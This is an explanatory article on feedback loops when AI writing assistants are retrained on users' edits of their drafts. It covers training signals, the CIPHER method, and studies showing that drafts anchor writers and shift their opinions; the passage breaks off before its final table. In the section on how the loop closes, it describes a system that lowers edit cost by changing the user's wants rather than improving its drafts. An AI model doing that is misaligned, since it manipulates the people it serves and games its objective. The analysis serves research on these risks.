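# Feedback loops when AI systems learn from edits to their own drafts

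## How a writing assistant learns from the changes people make to its drafts

When a user asks an AI writing or coding assistant for an email, a clinical note or a piece of code, a language model drafts it, and the user changes whatever needs changing before using it. Developers can keep both versions and train the next model on them, which researchers call learning from user edits. This differs from other ways of training models on human feedback because the user is editing text that the system supplied, so the feedback partly reflects the system's own output.

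Suppose a shop employee asks an AI assistant to reply to a customer whose parcel is late, and the assistant drafts four sentences: "I hope this email finds you well. Your order left our warehouse on Tuesday. It should reach you by Friday. Please don't hesitate to reach out with any questions." The employee replaces the first sentence with "Sorry about the delay", changes Friday to Monday because the courier has just phoned, and sends the email. She would never have written the closing line, but she leaves it because it does no harm. The product stores the request, the draft and the sent email, and some weeks later the company that makes the assistant trains a new version of the model on this record and thousands like it.

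At least one very large product now learns from such records. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub told individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, that from 24 April it would train on their interaction data unless they opted out. The listed data include "outputs accepted or modified by you". The change does not apply to business and enterprise customers.

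The notation here follows *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026). The task, $x$, is the request plus whatever else the model can read, such as the open document or the user's calendar. The model writes a draft, $y$, and the user keeps a text, $y'$. If she changes nothing, $y' = y$. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to draft $y$ on task $x$. The user's distribution, $q(y' \mid x, y)$, gives the probability that she ends up with $y'$ when the task is $x$ and the draft is $y$.

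Nobody knows $q$, and a developer sees only samples from it. The log also doesn't include the unaided text, which is what the same employee would have written for the same customer without seeing a draft.

### Three training signals from one edit

The most direct use of the record is to treat the edited text as an example to copy. This is supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an already capable model further on a smaller, more specific set of data, and "supervised" means that each item comes with the answer the model should give. With $n$ stored records, the developer looks for the model that maximises

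$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i).$$

Fine-tuning with this formula makes the texts that users kept as probable as possible, given the tasks. The draft $y$ does not appear in the formula, but its words appear throughout the data. The model wrote 21 of the 26 words in the email that the employee sent. Fine-tuning treats those 21 the same as the five she typed, so the closing line that she merely put up with becomes an example for the model to imitate. When a user leaves a draft unchanged, fine-tuning trains the model to produce the same text again.

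A second use of the record looks only at the comparison. The employee had $y$ and turned it into $y'$, so presumably she prefers $y'$, and the two together form a preference pair. Developers have long used such pairs to fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a task and a text and returns a single number, an estimate of how good people would find that text. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula,

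$$P(y' \text{ preferred to } y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way; a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts $r$ until the choices in the data come out as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce texts that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, stresses that the "chosen" text in a pair need not be correct or even good. It only beat the alternative shown.

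Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, built reward models from 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with an expert's improved version, which they always treated as the preferred one. Their best reward model picked the better of two texts in 74% of cases on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements, while most of the general-purpose models they tried did barely better than chance. They also trained a second model to edit as the experts had, and used the reward model to choose among several of its revisions. Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences in 66% of cases. The experts made their edits for a research corpus rather than while writing their own correspondence, and the evidence covers only a single pass from edits to new text.

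Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without the separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities serve as the scores, and training maximises the average over all pairs of

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

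Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model made before training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to that copy. Each fraction measures how much more probable a text is under the new model than under the copy. The formula's value rises when the edited text's fraction increases relative to the draft's, and training has the strongest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

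Unlike fine-tuning, preference training gives the model almost no signal about the closing line the employee tolerated. The line appears in both texts, so its contributions nearly cancel, though not exactly, because the words before it differ. If the employee leaves the whole draft unchanged, the two fractions are identical and their difference is zero whatever the model does, so the model learns nothing from that record.

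The remaining signal is the amount of work. Edit cost, written $c = \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y, y')$, is usually the Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Counting in words, the new opening costs the employee seven (four replacements and three deletions) and the new weekday one, so $c = 8$ on a draft of 29 words. A developer can fit a model $f$ that predicts this number from the task and the draft alone, by minimising

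$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i, y_i) - c_i\big)^2,$$

and then train the assistant to produce drafts with a low predicted cost, again with a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Misra and colleagues analyse this route mathematically but left it out of their experiments because it was hard to implement.

Edit cost is a crude measure. Changing the weekday is the most important edit to the email, but it accounts for only an eighth of the total. An untouched draft gets the best possible score, zero, whether the user was delighted with it or too rushed to edit it.

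Untouched drafts may well be the majority of the records. In *Introducing*, a launch post for the automatic drafts in the email program Superhuman Mail, Vohra put the share sent unedited at 60%. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show why people left the drafts alone. But if it is anywhere near typical, a developer's choice of signal determines whether most of the data count as text to imitate, no information, or a perfect score.

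### Why developers want edits

The usual alternative is to pay people to compare outputs. According to Lambert, a small contract for such comparisons takes six weeks and costs about $500,000, and much of the early data is thrown away for poor quality. The comparisons also become less useful as the model changes, because preference training works best on outputs from the current model or a closely related one. Edits avoid both problems because users make them every day at no charge, always on drafts from the model in service at the time.

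Misra and colleagues also make an argument about quality. A paid annotator has no use for the text, whereas the employee has to send the email under her own name, so she has a reason to get it right. That seems correct, but she only needs an email that is good enough, so she has little reason to correct harmless flaws.

### The wish behind the edit

All three signals need an assumption to connect the edit with what the user wants: she had a wish before the draft appeared, and the edit reveals it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, state it openly. In their framework a hidden preference drives every edit the user makes, and an assistant that knew the preference would keep edits to a minimum. (Their own method, CIPHER, writes its guess at the preference into the prompt and leaves the model itself alone.)

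Gao and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated user, the language model GPT-4 with a written list of preferences such as "informal, conversational, short, no closing" for emails to friends. The simulated user checked each draft against the list and rewrote it only if it didn't match. The assumption cannot fail in this test, because the researchers wrote down the preferences before any draft existed. They acknowledge that real preferences may change over time or depend on information unavailable to the assistant.

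Misra and colleagues turn the assumption into an equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}.$$

If the ideal assistant $\pi_\star$ would write $y'$ three times as often as $y$, then users turn $y$ into $y'$ three times as readily as they turn $y'$ into $y$. Editing may be slow and partial, but it moves drafts towards a fixed target. That target, $\pi_\star$, is the starting model's distribution tilted towards drafts that people edit little on average, so a phrase that people mildly dislike but never bother to delete scores as well as one they would have chosen. The definition does not include the text people would have written without the assistant.

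Real edits also cast doubt on the assumption in another way, because some depend on information the model never had. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from a product that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical note. It estimates that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one such change. The employee's "Monday" is another example. It corrects a fact rather than expressing a taste, and since $x$ doesn't mention the courier's call, a model that learns to imitate the edit learns to make up delivery dates.

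It can be hard to tell why someone changed a draft, even with the two versions side by side. Jeong and colleagues showed nurse practitioners 25 changes and asked whether each was a general improvement or one clinician's personal style. All three raters of a change agreed in only 16 cases. The 25 changes came from simulated edits, whereas the 45% estimate comes from real clinicians at work.

An older idea asks less of the edit. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, proposed that a system should treat a user's correction as an improvement on what it offered, without supposing that the correction is the best possible result. They called this coactive learning. Let $U(x, y)$ be the value of a result to the user, $y^\star$ the best result there is, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. Feedback is "$\alpha$-informative" if

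$$U(x, y') - U(x, y) \ge \alpha\,\big(U(x, y^\star) - U(x, y)\big),$$

so that each correction closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap. If the draft is worth 4 to the user and the best text 10, then $\alpha = 0.5$ requires an edited text worth 7 or more. With a smaller $\alpha$ the system learns more slowly, but it still learns the right thing.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the premise on people using search results instead of prose. Sixteen students answered ten questions with Google, some of them unknowingly using result lists that were in reverse order or had the top two entries swapped. The researchers moved the results that each student had clicked to the top of the list, and five assessors separately judged how relevant the results were. The rearranged list was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. So corrections usually improved on what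 the system had offered, even when it had offered bad results. The study did not measure whether the corrections would have been different if the system had offered different results.

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to text in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. They argue that a user will fix some errors but is unlikely to rewrite the whole draft, so training should treat the edited text as the better half of a preference pair, not as a gold standard. This is more sensible than plain imitation because the edit no longer has to reach the user's ideal. But the method still assumes that $U$, the scale on which the edit counts as an improvement, exists before the draft and isn't changed by it.

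### How the loop closes

Companies rarely train a model only once. Retraining means training the model on data gathered while people used its previous version, then releasing the new version and gathering the next batch of data from its use. Lambert cites Meta's Llama 2, whose developers collected preference data in 14 stages.

Version $t$ of the model writes drafts, users edit them, and the company trains version $t+1$ on the results. Version $t+1$ then writes drafts for the same users, so their next edits start from its drafts. No known study follows this whole cycle with real writers, so the evidence has to come from studies of its separate steps.

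A short formula shows where the system's own output enters. Across all the drafts that version $t$ might produce, the edited texts for task $x$ follow the distribution

$$\sum_{y} q(y' \mid x, y)\,\pi_t(y \mid x),$$

and supervised fine-tuning pulls version $t+1$ towards exactly this mixture. If users ignored the draft, $q$ would not depend on $y$, the term $\pi_t$ would drop out, and the new model would learn to write as users do unaided. Otherwise some of $\pi_t$ stays in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model closes 90% of its emails with "Please don't hesitate to reach out", that users left to themselves would do so in 10%, and that they delete the line one time in three and never add it. The line then survives in 60% of the sent emails, and 60% is the rate that the next version learns. This is the danger of feeding a system's habits back to it: they persist because people tolerate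 them.

A feedback loop can form without any training. Superhuman's drafts copy the tone, length and structure of emails the user has already sent. The company says on its product page that it never uses customers' email to train external AI models. But the sent emails include Superhuman's own earlier drafts, unless the product leaves them out.

The other danger is that a system may lower the edit cost by changing the user. The expected cost depends on both the drafts and the user's behaviour, $q$, so it can fall because the drafts come closer to what the user wants or because the user comes to want, or at least accept, what the drafts contain. Changing the user brings no benefit when a system trains on a fixed batch of old records, because the edits in it have already happened. But the objective that Gao and colleagues set adds up one user's edit costs over a long series of tasks, so a draft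 that made her less demanding would lower every later term in the sum. This could not happen in their simulation because the simulated user could not change.

Product figures do not distinguish between the two explanations either. GitHub reports that users accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages after the company began training on Microsoft employees' interaction data. Users could have accepted more because the code was better or because they had grown used to how Copilot writes it.

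## Why an edited text resembles the draft it started from

An edited text can resemble its draft even when the draft had no influence on it. If the assistant happens to write exactly what the shop employee would have written, she leaves it alone and nothing is lost. A draft-shaped edit is different: its result lies closer to the draft than the unaided text would have. With $u$ for the unaided text and $d$ for a distance such as the number of changed words, an edit is draft-shaped when

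$$d(y', y) < d(u, y).$$

Suppose that without a draft, the employee would have written "Sorry about the delay. The courier says your parcel will arrive on Monday." Turning the draft into that email would take 27 word changes, but she made only 8, so the draft influenced what she sent. This effect can't be measured from the log, which contains only $y$ and $y'$ and not the email she would have written without a draft.

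To measure a draft's influence, researchers can also ask people to write without one. People rarely word a reply the same way twice, so researchers compare averages over many texts. These studies use real people, though most are paid participants, and examine how the draft affects the edited text or the writer's later views.

### Edited texts beside unaided ones

In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists first answered invented messages from cancer patients as they would in practice. They then edited replies drafted by GPT-4 until the drafts were fit to send. The unaided replies averaged 34 words, the GPT-4 drafts 169 and the edited replies 160.

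The researchers also sorted the content of the replies into ten categories. They found no detectable difference between the edited replies and the drafts, but a clear one between the edited and the unaided replies. Compared with the unaided replies, GPT-4's drafts less often included instructions to come in for an examination, and more often included explanations of the condition or advice on self-care. Doctors also agreed more about what to tell the same patient when they edited drafts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting GPT-4's assessment of the case and not just its phrasing.

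Translators faced this situation earlier in post-editing, where they correct the output of a machine translation system instead of starting from a blank page. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) measured how varied a translation's vocabulary was by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. In all six comparisons, post-edited translations had a less varied vocabulary than unaided ones but a more varied one than raw machine output. For Chinese news translated into English, the ratio was 4.8% lower in post-edited translations than in unaided ones, and 7.0% lower in machine output. Translators probably put some variety back, but not all of it.

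The effect is small, and in one comparison it was not statistically significant. The groups also differed in the subtitle data, where professionals did the post-editing while some of the unaided translators may have been amateurs. An earlier study by Daems and colleagues, which Toral cites, found no sign of post-editese. But Toral also found that, in the subtitle data, output from the newer neural systems needed fewer corrections than output from the older statistical ones, yet had less variety both before and after post-editing. This matters for any system that learns from how much its drafts are edited, because the amount of editing fell while the machine's influence on the text grew.

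Even heavy editing doesn't necessarily remove a draft's original characteristics. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people revised abstracts of scientific papers, some written by AI and some by humans. They made about 300 edit actions per abstract, and the AI-written ones became more concise. But the original differences between the AI-written and human-written abstracts, such as those in structure and overall coherence, remained.

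### Four causes that leave the same log

The employee may have kept the closing line, "Please don't hesitate to reach out with any questions", to save effort. Or she may have been anchored. Anchoring is the influence of something seen first on a later judgement, and after reading the line she may find an email without it curt. Or months of such emails may have made her want warmer endings, which would be an induced preference shift, a change in what the user wants caused by the system's outputs. Or the draft may have improved on what she had in mind, since customers with questions do write back and she would have invited them to if she had thought of it.

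Each cause predicts something different once researchers look beyond the log.

| Why she kept the line | If editing gets easier or careful work pays more | If she compares finished emails a week later | If she next writes without a draft | By criteria she wrote down before seeing a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It saved effort | She deletes it | She prefers the email without it | She leaves it out | No improvement |
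| It anchored her | She still keeps it | She prefers the email without it, once the pull fades | She leaves it out | No improvement |
| It changed what she wants | She still keeps it | She prefers the email with it | She writes it | No improvement |
| It was better | She still keeps it | She prefers the email with it | She writes it, if she remembers | Improvement |

Anchoring can also be tested more directly. Researchers could give one group a draft that offers the customer £5 in compensation and another group a draft that offers £20, tell everyone that the amount was chosen at random, and ask each person to type a figure into an empty box. Typing the draft's figure would take as much effort as typing a different one, and a random amount contains no advice. If the £20 group still offered more, anchoring would be the natural explanation.

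The criteria in the last column are the hardest to obtain. The employee has to record them before any draft appears, and she may still leave out something she would have noticed when reading a good draft.

The tests can also disagree. Suppose the assistant breaks down after three months and the employee, writing alone, types the closing line herself. A week later she compares two versions of an email and picks the one without it. The assistant has changed what she wants according to the writing test, but not according to the comparison test. She may type the line out of habit, because it comes to mind first when she is busy. If so, having her write more emails would only show the habit again. The answer depends on whether "what she wants" means what she does unprompted or what she chooses on reflection. A developer who trains on her emails has to choose between these meanings and may do so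 without realizing it.

Unaided text is also an imperfect standard for comparison. Writing from scratch takes effort, so the oncologists' 34-word replies may be shorter than they would have liked. Using an assistant can also affect how well people write afterwards. In *Borrowed or kept*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had participants write one essay under different conditions and then, 15 to 20 minutes later, another with no AI. Participants told to adopt AI text with minimal changes reasoned slightly worse in the second essay than those who had never had the AI ($d = 0.28$, where $d$ is the difference between groups in standard deviations). Those who had to commit to a position and an outline before the AI became available did no worse than the group that never had it. So a later text can change because the writer is thinking less carefully, even if her opinions are the same.

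### When people keep what they don't want

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of them containing planted errors. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. No doctor wants to send a patient wrong advice, so this result rules out two of the causes, a new preference and a better text. The physicians either saved themselves the work of checking or let the draft's assessment guide their own.

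Records from real clinical work are harder to interpret. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital where clinicians used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. When they used more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of its words reached the patient. They wrote faster with a draft, but reading took longer, and the total time hardly changed. The researchers suggest that clinicians might value the drafts for reducing mental effort, for clearer phrasing or for a more empathetic tone. The log is consistent with all of these reasons for keeping a draft's wording.

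The amount of editing also depends on who people think wrote the draft. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, asked researchers to prepare abstracts for a hypothetical conference, with incentives to get them accepted. When participants didn't know the source, they edited human-written abstracts more than AI-written ones. When they did know, the difference disappeared, mainly because they made fewer changes to the human-written ones. Reviewers accepted both kinds about equally often. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI's suggestions after reading an overview of the values it supposedly held, although most of the suggestions were neutral towards those values. A developer who treats the amount of editing as a measure of the draft's quality would misread both results.

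Drafts can also influence people when keeping their own answer would be easier. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a deliberately biased AI's answer and could keep their own or switch. They switched in about 33% of trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% where it agreed. Saving effort can't explain the switching, but participants may have believed that the AI knew better, and the experiment doesn't separate that belief from anchoring.

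### When writers prefer the AI's version

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether people think the AI's text is better. In Study 1, 1,501 British adults each considered three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of 100 words or more. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then received their rating, their list or their paragraph and wrote its own paragraph. Participants edited this until it reflected their opinion, then chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

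Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time. Most edits were minor, with a median similarity to the original of 0.96, where 1 means identical. Writers strictly preferred the AI version in 63.0% of cases and their own in 15.7%. In 52.1% of the cases where they preferred the AI version, or about a third of all cases, they said this was because it reflected their opinion better than what they had written themselves.

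Both paragraphs were finished by that stage, and choosing either took the same effort, so convenience is a poor explanation for the preference. It could still explain why writers left 77% of the AI paragraphs unchanged.

Röttger and colleagues then asked 10,017 other people to read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. For this comparison they used the AI paragraphs as edited by the writers, excluding cases where the writer had preferred her own version. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4 to 5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident. The paragraphs also seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. All three models had broadly similar effects. The shifts were largest when the model had seen only the writer's rating, but they persisted even when it was asked to rewrite her whole paragraph.

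The AI also made writers seem more alike. Those whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Edited paragraphs used as training data would therefore understate how much users differ.

When Röttger and colleagues asked the writers how acceptable various changes would be, clearer writing scored 80.8 out of 100, but seeming more politically extreme scored only 35.0. Yet the writers mostly kept and preferred paragraphs that made them seem more extreme. They might not have known that AI does this, or they might have accepted it in exchange for a clearer text.

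Study 2 tested the first explanation. Another 669 writers followed the same procedure, but some had to acknowledge a warning before editing and again before choosing. The warning described changes that earlier writers had disliked (such as seeming more extreme), changes they had welcomed, or both, depending on the group. Without a warning, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred 57.8% of them. No version of the warning changed either figure significantly.

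Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference. This is convincing for ignorance of the general tendency, but the warning didn't tell writers how readers would see their own paragraphs, and they may have assumed that theirs were fine. A trade-off does fit another result, in which fewer writers preferred the AI's version when the researchers selected drafts that distorted the writers' stance less.

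Some of the distortion the researchers measured could be an improvement, because they measured it against the writer's own paragraph, which can also be misleading. Someone with a firm view who writes hesitantly will look milder than she is, and a clearer text would correct that impression. Readers did tend to see clearer paragraphs as more extreme. But the writers disliked seeming extreme, which suggests that not all of the distortion is an improvement.

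The stakes in these studies were low. Röttger and colleagues point out that people with something personal or professional to lose might check an AI's text more carefully and edit it more. The direction of the shift may also depend on whether the model is given the writer's position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants wrote about whether money buys happiness, and the proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than in the control group. Röttger's models were always given the writer's position. A model without that information may be more likely to hedge.

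### Whether the writer's own views change

A writer who keeps an AI's argument may also come to believe it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw short suggested continuations as they wrote, rather than complete drafts. The suggestions came from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

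Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side the assistant favoured, an effect of $d = 0.5$ on the opinions in their posts. Their answers in a later survey shifted less. After writing with the assistant that favoured social media, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group ($d = 0.22$). The critical assistant moved answers the other way by $d = 0.19$. This difference between posts and survey answers suggests that people wrote some things they did not come to believe.

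Saving effort explains part of the effect on the posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, participants who finished in under 160 seconds shifted by 0.38, while those who took four to six minutes shifted by 0.20. But participants chose their own pace, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants after the task what they had thought before it, because they worried that asking beforehand would make people stick to their stated view. The assistant had slightly shifted even these recollections, so any test based on a user's earlier wishes has to record those wishes before the user sees a draft.

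*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

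In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, and the control group did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, made no difference. This is good evidence that an assistant can change what people say they think. Nobody yet knows whether the change lasts, because the researchers measured only short-term effects. They also used assistants that they had deliberately made one-sided.

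For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant and analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading and judging suggestions. The odds that they wrote about a topic were about 4 times as high after they saw a suggestion on it, and 1.65 times as high when counting only the words they typed themselves. Bhat and colleagues caution that this analysis is not strictly causal.

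The interviews show all of these causes. One participant treated the suggestions as a default, and another said the suggestions included subjects, such as misinformation, that the participant would not have thought of alone. Some participants reworded a suggestion but kept its idea, and others rejected a suggestion and then wrote a reply to it. In both cases, counting changed words would understate the assistant's influence. Participants generally felt in control because they could always change the text.

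### What an edit log can identify

Language models choose their words partly at random, so edit logs can contain different drafts for similar requests, which makes it possible to measure a draft's effect. If users always ended up with the email they would have written anyway, the closing line would be equally common in the final emails whether or not the draft included it. In the invented example from earlier, users kept the line in two thirds of the emails that started with it and added it to none of the others. As long as chance decided which drafts had the line, and not something about the customer, the log shows that the draft affected the final email and by how much.

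The log doesn't show how often users would have written the line unaided. The example put it at 10%, but any rate from zero to two thirds could produce the same records, depending on how many people keep a line they don't want and how many do without one they would have liked. A million more emails would make the two-thirds figure more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

The company can't identify the cause from the log either. If a user deletes the line less often each month, she may have grown to like it, stopped noticing it, or begun to trust the assistant enough to send drafts unread. To learn what she would write unaided, the company needs emails she wrote without seeing a draft, and after months of using the assistant, even those may contain its phrases.

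## What one round of training on edited drafts teaches the model

An invented example can include what people would have written without a draft, which a log does not record. Suppose 100 shop employees each answer a customer whose parcel is late, using an AI draft that ends with "Please don't hesitate to reach out with any questions." Twenty of them want the line and would add it if it were missing. Thirty dislike it and delete it. The other fifty would neither add the line nor delete it. Nobody changes anything else.

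Of the 100 emails, 20 would include the line if they were written without drafts, but 70 include it after editing. How often the next model includes the line depends on which of the three training signals the developer uses.

### One closing line, three training signals

If $p$ is the probability that the new model writes the line, supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, maximises

$$0.7\log p + 0.3\log(1-p),$$

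which is highest at $p = 0.7$. The new model therefore writes the line in 70% of its drafts. This is an improvement on 100%, because training has picked up the 30 deletions. But it counts the 50 indifferent employees as if they had asked for the line.

Collecting more emails would not solve this. Misra and colleagues prove a bound on the error of imitation that has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of records, $n$, grows. The other comes from the distance between the edited texts and the ideal ones, and does not depend on $n$.

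In preference training, the model learns nothing from the 70 untouched drafts. In each of the 30 deletions, the email without the line is preferred to the email with it. Because there are only two possible endings, the DPO formula for one pair reduces to $\log\sigma(\beta s)$, where $s$ is the amount by which training has lowered the log-odds of the line, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This value keeps rising as $s$ grows and has no maximum, so how far training lowers the log-odds depends on the developer's settings.

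Suppose the old model wrote the line 99% of the time, and the developer stops training when $\beta s$ reaches 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance that the shorter email is preferred. With $\beta = 0.5$, the new model writes the line in about 20% of its drafts. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes the line less than once in a billion drafts. The 20% matches the unaided rate only by coincidence, because the employees who want the line have no effect on training. If 60 employees wanted it and 10 were indifferent, the log would be the same, and preference training would remove a line that most employees want.

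More varied drafts would help. If half the drafts, chosen at random, had lacked the line, 15 employees would have deleted it and 10 would have added it, so the pairs would show that opinion was divided. Misra and colleagues rely on counting edits in both directions when they show that edits can follow the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example, every draft has the line, so nobody can add it.

A preference pair also doesn't record why the edited text was better, so preference training can amplify a bias that happens to accompany quality. The pair doesn't show whether the change would suit everyone or only some people, either. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for users' follow-up messages rather than for edits.

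The third signal is edit cost, counted here as the number of words employees delete or add. The line has nine words, so the 30 deletions remove 270 words, or 2.7 per draft. If the drafts left the line out, 20 employees would add it, which comes to 1.8 words per draft. A model that can't tell the employees apart would save them work by never writing the line. But the developer's cost model was trained only on drafts with the line, so its prediction for drafts without it is a guess. Training removes the line if that prediction is too low and keeps it if the prediction is too high. In their mathematical analysis, Misra and colleagues guard against predictions that are too low by using the highest edit cost that fits the data. This is a sensible precaution against unusual drafts, but here it would favour keeping the closing line.

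### How a system can confirm its own guess

Untouched drafts can also mislead a system that never retrains its model. CIPHER, the 2024 method that Gao and colleagues tested on a simulated user, keeps a history of past tasks, each with a short description of what the user seemed to prefer. For every new task, it goes through these steps:

1. CIPHER searches its history for the most similar earlier tasks. Gao and colleagues tried using one and using five.
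2. It takes the descriptions stored with those tasks. If there are several, a language model merges them into one.
3. The language model writes a draft, with an instruction to follow the description.
4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER counts the changed tokens.
5. If the count is above a threshold, the language model compares the two versions and writes a new description that would explain the edit. CIPHER stores this description with the task.
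6. If the count is at or below the threshold, CIPHER stores the description that it used to write the draft.

In the last step, the system records its own guess as the user's preference. Gao and colleagues use this rule because a language model asked to explain a very small edit would conclude that the user had no preference, even if the draft had just satisfied one. But CIPHER also applies the rule when the user only tolerates the draft.

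Suppose an employee replaces "I hope this email finds you well" with "Sorry about the delay". The language model describes her preference as "apologetic, warm, offers further help". She did want an apology, but the model added the offer of help on its own. The next draft contains both, she doesn't edit it, and CIPHER stores the whole description again. After four more such emails, the five most similar tasks could all have this description, although none of those five entries came from an edit. If she then deletes the offer once, her correction is only one of the five descriptions that the language model merges next time.

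Edits can fall sharply while the system's description of the user is still often wrong. In the simulation, CIPHER's best versions reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. But the version with the lowest edit distance on emails was the worst of the four at identifying the user's preference. Its description was closer to the correct preference than to the three alternatives in 36% of rounds, compared with 44% to 49% for the other versions and 25% by chance. The results varied a lot between the three runs, so the ranking of the versions may not hold.

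Gao and colleagues also ran a small test in which they gave people a preference to work from. Seven people compared CIPHER's summaries with ones that the same language model had written from the true preference, and they chose CIPHER's in only about a quarter of the comparisons. But when three people edited a separate set of summaries to fit the preference, they left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged. People can evidently leave a summary unedited even if they would prefer a different one.

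Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, criticise the simulation on similar grounds. Its user either accepts a draft or edits it, so the system can't distinguish a draft that meets 65% of the preferences from one that meets all of them. An accepted draft also doesn't prompt the system to improve its guess. They found a correlation of only −0.43 between the accuracy of a description and the edit distance, partly because a language model can word the same task very differently each time, even with the same description.

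Their replacement test removes the draft's influence. The simulated user writes her own version without seeing the system's, and the system learns by comparing the two. Their method, PROSE, keeps revising its description and writing a new version until the new version matches the user's text or it reaches a limit on attempts. It then splits the description into separate parts and drops any that the user's earlier texts don't support. In the example, PROSE would probably drop "offers further help", because the employee's own emails contain no such offer. PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER on this test, but it needs texts that the user wrote alone, and a user whose assistant drafts everything writes few of those.

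### Thorough and partial editors

Misra and colleagues compared training signals on the same summary and email tasks. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts, and a larger one, Qwen 3 32B, played the user. The thorough version of this simulated user edited each draft to fit every preference on its list, while the partial version acted on a random selection of those preferences each time. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user, trained Llama on them, and tested the trained models on 200 new tasks, always with the thorough user.

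The table shows the average amount of editing in the test, as a fraction of the draft's length. A value of 1 means the user changed as many words as the draft contained. The combined loss is a weighted sum of the imitation and preference formulas. In the last row, the system had all three trained models and gradually learned which one led to the fewest edits.

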